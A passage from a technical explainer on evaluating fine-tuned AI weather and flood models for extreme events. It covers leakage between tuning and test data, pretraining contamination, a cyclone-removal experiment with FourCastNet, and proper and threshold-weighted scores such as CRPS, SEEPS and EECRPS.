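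Tsao and colleagues fixed the boundary before generating any storms, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. But they instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has the harder job of predicting from the weather whether one is coming.

### Leakage between tuning and test data

The copying forecaster did well on a random split because neighbouring days came from the same flood. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (2026) warns that random splits of such data overstate generalisation and recommends tests that account for space and time, including for fine-tuned models. Overlapping examples leak information even more directly, because the same observations can appear in both the training and test sets.

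Suppose the gauge reports every hour. Each example uses 24 hours of river levels to forecast the next 12, and a new example starts every three hours. During the five-metre flood, the river rises five centimetres an hour for 48 hours. Five examples fit inside the rise, starting at hours 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

The hydrologist puts a random fifth of all examples in the test set, including the one that starts at hour 6. The correct answers for that example are the levels from hour 30 to hour 42. The example that starts at hour 9 runs to hour 45, so it and the one that starts at hour 12 both contain all of these levels. At least one of the other four examples from the rise is almost certain to be in the tuning set, since the chance that all four land in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

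With the random split, a copying forecaster that matches changes in level finds another example from the same flood and correctly forecasts a rise of 60 centimetres over 12 hours. Suppose the hydrologist instead withholds the whole flood, and the fastest rise in the other four floods is two centimetres an hour. The same forecaster then predicts a rise of 24 centimetres, which is 36 centimetres too low, an error that the random split had hidden.

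The hydrologist can fix this by assigning whole floods to the tuning or test set before cutting them into examples. If the test set covers a later period, the hydrologist should also discard examples that cross the cut-off date and leave a gap long enough for any flood in progress to end. Averages used to scale the inputs should come from the tuning data alone.

Choosing settings on the test flood is also a leak. With five floods, the hydrologist can keep one for the final test and validate on each of the other four in turn, tuning on the remaining three each time. Repeating this with each flood as the final test takes ten tuning runs per setting, because a model tuned without floods A and B can be validated on A when B is the final test, and on B when A is. The hydrologist then does five more runs with the chosen settings, each tuned on four floods and tested on the fifth. Methods that select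 which parameters to train need separate data for that choice too.

### When the event was in the pretraining data

Splitting the tuning data carefully doesn't help if the pretraining archive contains the withheld flood. The pretrained weights may already encode how that flood developed, and a method that leaves most of them unchanged could preserve that information. Any resulting advantage would look just like the one expected from preserving general knowledge.

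To check for this, the hydrologist should list every dataset the developers used, including data for any earlier fine-tuning and for choosing the released version, with the last date in each. Searching for the gauge's name isn't enough, because the same flood may also appear in a rainfall archive, in a neighbouring gauge's records or in a global weather reconstruction. Overlap is common among time-series models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites an audit in which all but a small minority of datasets had appeared in at least one model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

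A flood that happened after pretraining ended is the safest test. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* argues that even this test doesn't remove the familiarity a model gained in pretraining. If a model was pretrained on a river's readings up to 2024, its pretraining data can't include the river's 2026 flood, but it may have learned how that river usually behaves. That advantage is fair if the claim is about the same river, but not if it is about rivers that are new to the model.

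If there are too few later floods for a full test, the hydrologist can still look for signs of contamination. Suppose the untouched model's average error is 0.3 metres on floods from before the end of pretraining and 0.5 metres on later ones. A small model trained on neither group shows whether the later floods were harder. If its errors are 0.6 metres on both groups, pretraining exposure is a likely explanation for the untouched model's gap. If they are 0.6 and 0.8 metres, difficulty alone could explain it. A handful of floods gives only a rough estimate, and published work doesn't help much in guessing the size of the effect. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, researchers have shown a significant effect from contaminated test sets only in isolated cases.

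### Removing the strongest cyclones

Researchers can rule out contamination by training the model themselves. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

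They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. They built five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | Data removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
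| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random 25% of samples, none with a strong tropical cyclone | About the same as Full |
| noTC | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, about 25% | Intensification stalled near 980 hPa |
| noWP | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | Much better than noTC in that basin, but usually worse than Full |
| noNA | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | Much better than noTC in that basin, but worse than Full |

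They trained five models on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested them on twenty Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each model made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different initial conditions.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical. Almost all the Full and Rand forecasts reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. In every noTC forecast, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the twenty storms, the noTC models could predict some strengthening from a weak start, but the strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit of their training data. When a storm was already stronger than that at the start of the forecast, they predicted that it would weaken. A few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

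The comparison with Rand rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. The problem did not show in the average scores, because Full, Rand and noTC were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

The noTC data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because temperature contrasts between air masses drive them, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. An event can therefore be outside the range of the relevant training data even when each of its measurements, taken separately, has occurred before.

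Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin did much less harm. The noWP and noNA models each forecast strengthening for every storm tested in the basin whose strong storms were left out of training, often to well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, noWP did about as well as Full on three of the thirteen storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could apply what it learned from strong cyclones in one basin to similar cyclones in another.

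A later study of heavy rain in Dubai, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), fits this explanation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this transfer between regions "translocation". In April 2024, average rainfall over a box around Dubai reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The training data's maximum for that area was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

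The cyclone experiment tested one fairly old model on one kind of event, and newer evidence is mixed. In the largest test that Messori and colleagues review, a leading physics-based model beat three AI models on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, although the AI models mostly did better across all cases. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the opposite on heat for newer models that forecast a range of outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger relative advantage over a physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally.

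These newer results don't contradict the noTC result, because the models may have trained on comparable events. These results show how well current models forecast recent extremes, but not how much the forecasts depend on having seen similar events, which a removal test can measure.

### What the cyclone test implies for PEFT

Sun and colleagues trained all of FourCastNet's weights from scratch, so their experiment didn't test PEFT. They could not fine-tune an existing FourCastNet instead, because its training data would already have included the storms they wanted to withhold.

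If neither the pretraining data nor the tuning data contains comparable events, the noTC result is a reason to expect PEFT to fail. The noTC models couldn't extrapolate even though training could change every weight, and a small update tuned on the same weak storms would add no information about strong ones. This inference rests on one model and one hazard, and other events may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

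If a hydrologist removes large floods only from the tuning data, the pretrained weather model may still have learned from comparable storms elsewhere, as the noWP and noNA models had. The test measures how much of that knowledge remains after tuning and whether it transfers to the river. A good forecast would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model can extrapolate.

Sun and colleagues have published the weights of all 25 models, so a researcher could run a PEFT version without repeating the pretraining. They would tune the Full and noTC models on the same weak storms, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and test them on the twenty Category 5 storms. If a tuned Full model did worse than the original, the difference would measure how much skill tuning had removed. If a tuned noTC model forecast much stronger storms than before, without becoming unstable, that would be evidence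 of extrapolation. Adding a few strong storms to the tuning data would show how many examples each method needs.

The Dubai researchers fine-tuned on a modified training set because retraining GraphCast or AIFS would have cost too much. Fine-tuning can show how a model responds to a change in its data, but it doesn't reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining. A model that can still forecast a withheld kind of event afterwards may be using that earlier learning.

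### The comparisons

LoRA's score on the withheld flood means little on its own. Six comparisons, all using the same split and inputs, help to explain it.

| Comparison | Question left open without it |
|---|---|
| Untouched pretrained model | Did tuning improve forecasts of the event or make them worse? |
| Linear probe | Did the pretrained features need to change? |
| Full fine-tuning | Did limiting the update help or hurt? |
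| Small model trained from scratch | Was a large pretrained model worth using at all? |
| Persistence or another simple rule | Did the model learn anything beyond the obvious pattern? |
| PEFT with equal effort spent on its settings | Did the method cause the difference, or the search for good settings? |

The tuned model has to be compared with the untouched model on the events themselves, because average error can fall while detection of extremes gets worse. *TailWeather* (2026) describes an experiment that added a small trainable correction to the output of a frozen FourCastNet and gave extra weight to extreme conditions in training. The correction reduced the average error in surface wind by 30–55% at seven days, but detection of extreme events became worse for every hazard, lead time and test year. If the untouched weather model has never forecast river levels, this comparison isn't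 possible for river forecasts, but the hydrologist can still check whether tuning has damaged the model's rainfall forecasts.

Comparing against the small model tests whether pretraining was worth the effort in practice. It doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the small model also differs in size and design. To isolate that effect, the hydrologist would need to train the same large network from random starting weights, and it might badly overfit five floods.

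Persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, can score well on rare events without predicting the start of any of them. The river spent 30 days above four metres across five floods. If each flood was an unbroken run of days, a persistence forecast one day ahead misses the first day of each flood and gives a false alarm on the day after it ends. It still gets 25 of the 30 flood days right, and 25 of its 30 flood warnings are correct, which is 83% on both measures. Simple rules can also beat large models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* cites a study of cloud-computing data in which repeating the value from the previous seasonal cycle beat every foundation model at every forecast length.

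Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, because the best of many trials looks good partly by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the error on the validation floods varies between settings with a standard deviation of five centimetres. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of twenty trials will beat a single trial by about nine centimetres on average. The trials for each method should cover a range of learning rates that suits it and use the same validation floods. LoRA trials usually need less computation, so a fixed computing budget would allow more of them. Giving each method the same budget is also fair if the budget is the practical limit, provided that the hydrologist reports the number of trials for each method.

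## Choosing scores for rare events

The hydrologist next needs a score to rank the models. The usual score is average error, which mostly reflects performance on ordinary days because they outnumber flood days by more than 200 to one.

Suppose model A's forecasts are wrong by 10 centimetres on ordinary days and 30 centimetres on flood days, while model B's are wrong by 9 centimetres on ordinary days and 150 centimetres on flood days. Over 7,300 days with 30 flood days, the average error is 10.1 centimetres for A and 9.6 for B. B therefore scores better on average error, although its errors on flood days are five times as large.

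Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight. The root-mean-square error is 10.2 centimetres for A and 13.2 for B, so A now scores better. But if B's flood errors were 70 centimetres, still more than twice A's, B would score better on squared error too.

### Why scoring only the floods misleads

Scoring only the flood days, an obvious remedy, rewards models for forecasting extremes too often, as Messori and colleagues warned. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

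Two forecasters predict an event that has a 1% chance of happening on any day. One says 1% every day, and the other, an alarmist, says 90%. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Days scored | Says 1% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only days with the event | 0.98 | 0.01 |
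| All days | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The alarmist wins easily on event days, and only the other 99% of days reveal the false alarms.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with less crude forecasts. One third of the variance in the outcome was predictable and the rest was noise. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

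This happens because an extreme outcome is usually partly due to luck. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The effect weakens as the outcome becomes more predictable, so it is most serious for forecasts made many days ahead. When there is little enough noise, the perfect forecaster scores better even on extreme outcomes.

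A model that underestimates the largest floods on record is not necessarily flawed. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its forecast was too low. Even calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match how often events occur, will look too low if people check them only on such days.

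Grouping days by the forecast avoids this bias. The hydrologist can take every day on which a model forecast more than four metres and check whether the river's average height matched the average forecast. Errors on the withheld flood are still worth reporting because they show what went wrong, but models should be ranked by a score that includes the ordinary days.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If outcomes follow a distribution G, no other forecast has a better expected score than G itself. The score is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

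The squared gap in the example above, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest when q = p. On event days alone, the score is (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1 whatever the forecaster believes.

Giving event days extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the event has a 1% chance and each event day counts 99 times as much as an ordinary day. The forecaster then scores best by forecasting 50%, because the two kinds of day carry equal total weight. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and that the best forecast becomes the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled.

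The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities such as river level. A forecast states F(z), the probability that the level will be at or below z, for every z. If the observed level is y, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the river stayed at or below z and 0 if it went higher. CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and it has the same units as the forecast, here metres.

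Gneiting and Ranjan proposed a version in 2011 that emphasises extremes and remains proper:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome y. Forecasters get the best expected score at each threshold by reporting the probabilities they believe, so the same holds for any sum of these scores with fixed, non-negative weights. For floods above four metres, the simplest choice is w(z) = 1 when z is at least four metres and 0 otherwise.

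Suppose the river has a 10% chance of being at six metres tomorrow and a 90% chance of being at three. The honest forecast has F(z) = 0.9 between three and six metres, and the weight limits the score to the part from four to six. If the river reaches six metres, the score is 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. If it stays at three, the score is (0.9 − 1)² × 2 = 0.02.

| Forecast | River reaches 6 m | River stays at 3 m | Expected score |
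|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 6 m, 90% for 3 m | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Certain of 3 m | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Certain of 6 m | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

A forecast that gives six metres with certainty scores best if we count only the flood day, but by far the worst if we also count days without a flood.

When Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5% of outcomes in their simulation, the extremist also beat the perfect forecaster on ordinary CRPS, scoring 0.79 against 0.96 (lower is better). With threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, the perfect forecaster won, scoring 0.018 against 0.575. A third forecaster, who knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one.

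The threshold weight excludes differences between forecasts below four metres. Two forecasts that agree above that level get the same score, even if one predicts a normal river level tomorrow and the other predicts a peak just below the threshold. The hydrologist should therefore also report ordinary CRPS. A weight that rises gradually around four metres also reduces the problem. Neither kind of weight makes a small sample more informative. In these simulations, statistical tests with weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests with unweighted ones.

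Likelihood scores penalise a different mistake, which is giving no chance to an event that then happens. One version, the censored likelihood score, is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the observed level on a flood day. On an ordinary day, it is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of no flood. The forecaster who was certain of three metres gave a flood no chance, so a single flood would make that forecaster's score infinite. Under threshold-weighted CRPS, the penalty for the same mistake is two metres.

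### Models that output a single number

Many weather and river models forecast a single value instead of a probability distribution. For these forecasts, CRPS equals the absolute error. To get the threshold-weighted version, the hydrologist replaces any forecast or observed level below four metres with four, then takes the absolute difference. A forecast of 3.5 metres when the river reaches five scores one metre. If both levels are below four metres, the score is zero.

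A forecast given as a single number can hide what the model has learned. The median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, and the mean minimises expected squared error. If the water level has a 10% chance of being 6 metres and a 90% chance of being 3 metres, the median is 3 metres and the mean is 3.3, so a model could estimate the chance of a 6-metre flood exactly and still never forecast one.

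Cao and colleagues trained their rain models on absolute error and report that the forecast maps were too smooth and lost fine detail. Retraining the models to output probabilities would reduce this smoothing more directly than changing the score.

### What scores cannot show about the far tail

Even a proper score can barely penalise a forecast for large errors far out in the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved this for every proper score, subject to technical conditions. They mix a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one and use the mixture as the forecast. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but for any share above zero, the heavier tail eventually dominates at the extremes.

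For example, suppose the river's daily peak exceeds its normal level by more than t metres with probability e^(−t). A mistaken forecaster puts 99% of the weight on this distribution and 1% on a heavier-tailed one, in which that probability is 1/(1 + t)².

| | True distribution | Mistaken forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS | 0.5 m | 0.5000026 m |
| Rise of more than 10 m | Once in 22,000 days | Once in 7,800 days |
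| Rise of more than 20 m | Once in 1.3 million years | Once in 120 years |

The forecaster overstates the chance of a 20-metre rise by a factor of about 11,000, but this worsens its score by less than three thousandths of a millimetre. Putting all the weight on rises above 10 metres increases the relative gap between the two scores about a hundredfold, but only to 0.055%.

This limit matters most for properties of the extreme tail itself, such as how quickly it shrinks or the highest possible level. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which scores can assess better. The hydrologist can score a model's forecasts of levels above four metres, but a good score doesn't establish that its probability for a 7.5-metre crest is right. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which applies proper scores to pretrained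 models for tabular data, acknowledges the same limitation.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem either. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, in two parts.

The first part is occurrence. The hydrologist adds up each day's forecast probability that the river will exceed four metres and compares the total with the number of days it did. If the probabilities add up to 20 and there were 30 flood days, the ratio of observed to forecast flood days is 1.5 and the model underforecasts floods. For the alarmist who forecasts 90% for an event with a 1% chance, the ratio is about 0.01.

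The second part is severity, which asks how high the river rose once it passed the threshold t. For each flood day, the hydrologist calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

If a forecast gave a 10% chance of exceeding four metres and a 2% chance of exceeding five, and the river reached five, the result is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8. Over many floods, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the floods were higher than the model predicted.

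This check uses only flood days, but it doesn't penalise an honest forecaster, because it compares each flood with what the forecast implied would happen if the river passed the threshold.

Both parts are necessary. A model that always assigns floods half their true probability can still predict their severity correctly. Another model might forecast the right number of floods overall but on the wrong days, so that the river rises most when the model forecasts only a small rise.

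*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail, or the reverse. Flood days, for example, are so rare that large errors on them barely affect a calibration check over all days. The paper proposes adding a penalty for poor tail calibration during training.

Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises. In practice, a check needs a threshold low enough for a sufficient number of floods to exceed it, and five are too few to show whether the severity values are evenly spread.

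### SEEPS and the upper limit on heavy rain

Cao and colleagues say that two weather scores, SEEPS and EECRPS, are designed to penalise errors on rare phenomena. They cite their method's results on both as evidence that it is robust to extreme weather, but neither score supports that claim well.

SEEPS stands for Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space. Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson (2010), in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP*, designed it for routine monitoring of rain forecasts. It divides weather at each place and time of year into three classes:

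- **Dry:** no more than 0.2 millimetres of rain.
- **Light:** the lower two thirds of the amounts that fall when it is wet.
- **Heavy:** the upper third of those amounts.

The penalties depend on p₁, the usual share of dry periods, and p₃, the usual share of heavy ones. Since heavy rain makes up a third of wet periods, p₃ = (1 − p₁)/3. *Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software scores, gives the full matrix:

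| Forecast | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | ½ × 1/(1 − p₁) | ½ × (1/p₃ + 1/(1 − p₁)) |
| Light | ½ × 1/p₁ | 0 | ½ × 1/p₃ |
| Heavy | ½ × (1/p₁ + 1/(1 − p₃)) | ½ × 1/(1 − p₃) | 0 |

For a place that is dry 60% of the time, p₃ is 0.4/3, or about 13%, and the penalties become:

| Forecast | Observed dry (60%) | Observed light (27%) | Observed heavy (13%) | Average if repeated every day |
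|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| Light | 0.83 | 0 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Heavy | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows that the score is equitable, meaning that always forecasting any one class gives the same average score as guessing at random. Rodwell and colleagues point out that the hit rate, the share of events that a model forecasts, is not equitable.

The penalties also adapt to the climate, so that scores from different regions can go into one average. Rodwell and colleagues' rainfall records include Formosa in Argentina, where about 80% of days in May are dry, and Baoshan in China, where about 10% of days in July are dry. The formula gives a penalty of 10 in Formosa and 2.2 in Baoshan for forecasting dry weather when heavy rain falls.

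The score is weak for extremes because it treats all heavy rain as one class. In the 60% dry example, that class covers about 49 days a year. If heavy rain starts at 12 millimetres, a dry forecast receives a penalty of 5 whether 13 or 200 millimetres fall. A forecast of 13 millimetres when 200 fall receives no penalty, because both amounts are heavy.

Rodwell and colleagues deliberately measured error by climatological probability, which makes the score much less sensitive to extreme values, including faulty readings, and so more stable for monitoring. They could accept any daily rainfall total below one metre as valid, but noted that scores for extreme weather would need stricter quality control.

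The standard settings also exclude places that are dry more than 85% or less than 10% of the time, so a flash flood in a desert may not count towards the score.

SEEPS can also favour a model that forecasts too much rain. Suppose, in the same 60% dry climate, the chances tomorrow are 60% dry, 20% light rain and 20% heavy rain. The expected penalty is 1.25 for forecasting dry, 1.25 for light and 0.96 for heavy, so forecasting heavy rain has the lowest expected penalty even though its chance is only 20%. In a comparison by COSMO, a consortium of European weather services, a model with a wet bias got a better SEEPS score because it missed fewer heavy events.

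A better SEEPS score is good evidence that a model distinguishes well between dry weather, light rain and heavy rain in an ordinary year, but it provides very little evidence of how well the model predicts record rain.

### EECRPS and the surprises it misses

Ashkboos, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ENS-10*, introduced the extreme event weighted CRPS, or EECRPS, along with a dataset for correcting weather forecasts. Each case in the dataset has an ensemble of ten forecasts, all from the same physics-based model with slightly different starting conditions. A second model has to turn them into a better probability forecast for two days ahead. The score is

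EECRPS = |EFI| × CRPS

The extreme forecast index (EFI) measures how far the ensemble differs from the physics-based model's usual forecasts for that place and time of year. Ashkboos and colleagues build this baseline from ten forecasts on each of nine nearby dates in each of 18 years, or 1,620 in all. The index runs from −1 to 1, and values above 0.8 or below −0.8 indicate very unusual weather.

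The weight therefore comes from the original ensemble, not the observed weather. This keeps EECRPS proper, because the weight is fixed before a model corrects the forecast, and multiplying that day's score by a fixed number doesn't change which forecast is best. If the weight came from each model's own corrected forecast, a model could reduce its penalties by forecasting ordinary weather.

The drawback of weighting the CRPS by |EFI| is that extremes missed by the ensemble get little weight. Suppose a corrected temperature forecast has a CRPS of 3 degrees on each of two days with record heat. On the first day, the ensemble clearly pointed to extreme heat and |EFI| is 0.8, so the error adds 2.4 to the total. On the second, the ensemble looked normal and |EFI| is 0.05, so the same error adds only 0.15. The second day's error counts one sixteenth as much, although users may need help most on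 such days.

In practice, EECRPS also adds very little to ordinary CRPS. Cao and colleagues report both scores for 23 versions of the correction task, including the raw ensemble, models trained from scratch, full fine-tuning and small updates. Some of their results for air temperature two metres above the ground appear below, with the ratio of the two scores added.

| Method | CRPS | EECRPS | EECRPS ÷ CRPS |
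|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.732 | 0.250 | 0.342 |
| U-Net trained from scratch | 0.661 | 0.226 | 0.342 |
| Linear probe | 0.649 | 0.222 | 0.342 |
| LoRA, 3.6 million parameters | 0.637 | 0.218 | 0.342 |
| Cao and colleagues' method, 3.2 million parameters | 0.618 | 0.211 | 0.341 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.206 | 0.341 |

The ratio lies between 0.340 and 0.342 for all 23, a range small enough to come almost entirely from rounding, so a method's CRPS is enough to predict its EECRPS. In the original benchmark, the ratio was also about 0.34 for every model that Ashkboos and colleagues tested on this temperature, and they noted that the two scores showed similar trends. In Cao and colleagues' results for the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere, the ratio is about 0.37, again nearly the same for every method.

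A constant ratio could mean that each method helps equally in ordinary and unusual cases, or that the weight is too weak to show a difference. Suppose 5% of cases have an |EFI| of 0.8 and the rest average 0.3. If a model has the same CRPS in both groups, the ratio is 0.325. If its CRPS is 10% worse in the unusual cases, the ratio rises only to 0.327.

Reporting CRPS separately for different ranges of |EFI| would be more informative, for example below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.8, and above 0.8. This groups cases by the original forecast rather than the outcome, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. A 10% loss in the unusual cases would show up as 10%, undiluted by the ordinary cases. But extreme events that the original forecast missed would still be grouped with the ordinary cases, so the hydrologist would also need a threshold-weighted score.

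### Scores for warnings

Many users need a yes-or-no warning that the river will cross four metres. Each forecast is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct forecast of no flood, and two common scores combine the first three:

Threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Exceedance F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Exceedance F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of events that had a warning). All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

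F1 can be calculated from the threat score, T, as F1 = 2T/(1 + T), so the two scores always rank models in the same order on the same set of forecasts. A win on both is therefore no stronger evidence than a win on one.

The persistence forecast, which never predicts the start of a flood, still has a threat score of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83. Scoring the first day of each flood separately would reveal this failure.

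Both scores depend heavily on how common the event is. Suppose a model warns of 80% of events and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other days, whatever the threshold. Over 10,000 days, it would produce these results:

| Share of days with the event | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Threat score | F1 | Miss rate + false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 180 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
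| 1% | 80 | 20 | 198 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The threat score falls from 0.68 to 0.04, even though the model separates events from other days just as well as before. A lower score at a higher rainfall threshold therefore doesn't by itself show that a model handles extremes worse. Threat scores from a wet region and a dry one aren't directly comparable either. Two models' scores are comparable when they are calculated on the same days at the same threshold.

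The last column adds the share of events missed to the share of other days with a false alarm. Rodwell, Haiden and Richardson, in *Developments in precipitation verification*, show that this sum is one minus the Peirce skill score, another common measure. The sum doesn't change with the frequency of the event, but it doesn't show how many of the warnings users receive would be wrong. When the event happens on 0.1% of days, only one warning in 26 is right.

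Scoring forecasts against a single threshold also ignores the size of the error. A forecast of 3.9 metres is a miss if the river reaches 4.1, while a forecast of 4.1 metres is a hit even if the river reaches 7.5. On a map, heavy rain forecast one grid square from where it falls counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

### Choosing when to warn

A model that outputs probabilities also needs a cut-off for issuing a warning, and the choice of cut-off can change the model's score as much as fine-tuning does. If the current threat score is T, adding a warning raises the expected score when the chance of the event is above T/(1 + T), which is 20% for a threat score of 0.25. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if the hydrologist chooses both cut-offs in the same way, using the validation floods.

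A precision-recall curve shows the results at every cut-off. Here are three points for a model tested on 7,300 days with 30 flood days:

| Warn if the probability exceeds | Warnings | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 150 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The cut-off with the highest F1, here 20%, isn't necessarily the best one to use. If a missed flood day is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is equivalent to 402 false alarms at the 50% cut-off, 220 at 20% and 183 at 5%, so the 5% cut-off is the best of the three even though it has the lowest F1.

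CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, also says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when a miss does enough harm. The forecaster can do this without distorting the probabilities. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should warn whenever the undistorted probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

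Precision-recall curves also depend on how common the event is. A model with no skill has a precision equal to the event's frequency, which is 0.4% for the flood days and would be 10% for an event that happened on one day in ten. An area under the curve of 0.3 would therefore be 75 times the no-skill value for the floods, but only three times that value for the more common event.

The curve depends only on how the model ranks the days by their probability of flooding. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the curve unchanged, although the model would now badly understate the risk. The Brier score at four metres would reveal that mistake.

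### Matching the score to the question

For the river, the best main score is threshold-weighted CRPS above four metres, calculated over all test days. Ordinary CRPS should be reported beside it to show whether forecasts that improved on floods got worse on normal days. The hydrologist should choose the main score before tuning, because afterwards they could pick the one on which a favoured method did best.

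| Question | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the error on a typical day? | Mean absolute error | Large errors on a few flood days |
| How good are the probabilities over all levels? | CRPS | Poor forecasts of rare levels |
| How good are the probabilities above four metres? | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Errors below four metres and in the far tail |
| Do floods happen as often, and rise as high, as the model expects? | Tail calibration | Whether the model can tell which days will flood |
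| Does a model separate dry, light and heavy rain? | SEEPS | Differences within heavy rain |
| Does a correction help when the ensemble already shows unusual weather? | CRPS by range of \|EFI\| | Extremes that the ensemble didn't anticipate |
| How well do warnings match events at one threshold? | Threat score or F1 | The size of errors and the cost of a miss |
| What can users gain by changing the cut-off for warnings? | Precision-recall curve | Probabilities that are too high or too low overall |

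## Counting events: when a difference in scores means something

Even with a proper score, one model can score better than another just because of which floods are in the test set. This risk depends on the number of independent events, which is usually far smaller than the number of hours, grid squares or forecast windows in the score.

### Why a thousand hours can amount to five observations

Suppose researchers test a smoke model on 1,000 hours of hazardous air from five wildfires, 200 hours from each. If the model gets the wind direction wrong for one fire, most of its forecasts for that fire will be wrong, so each extra hour adds little information. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for this kind of clustering. If each event contributes M observations, and the errors within an event have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is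 1 + (M − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. Dividing 1,000 by that factor gives the number of independent hours that would be equally informative:

| Correlation within a fire | Equivalent independent hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
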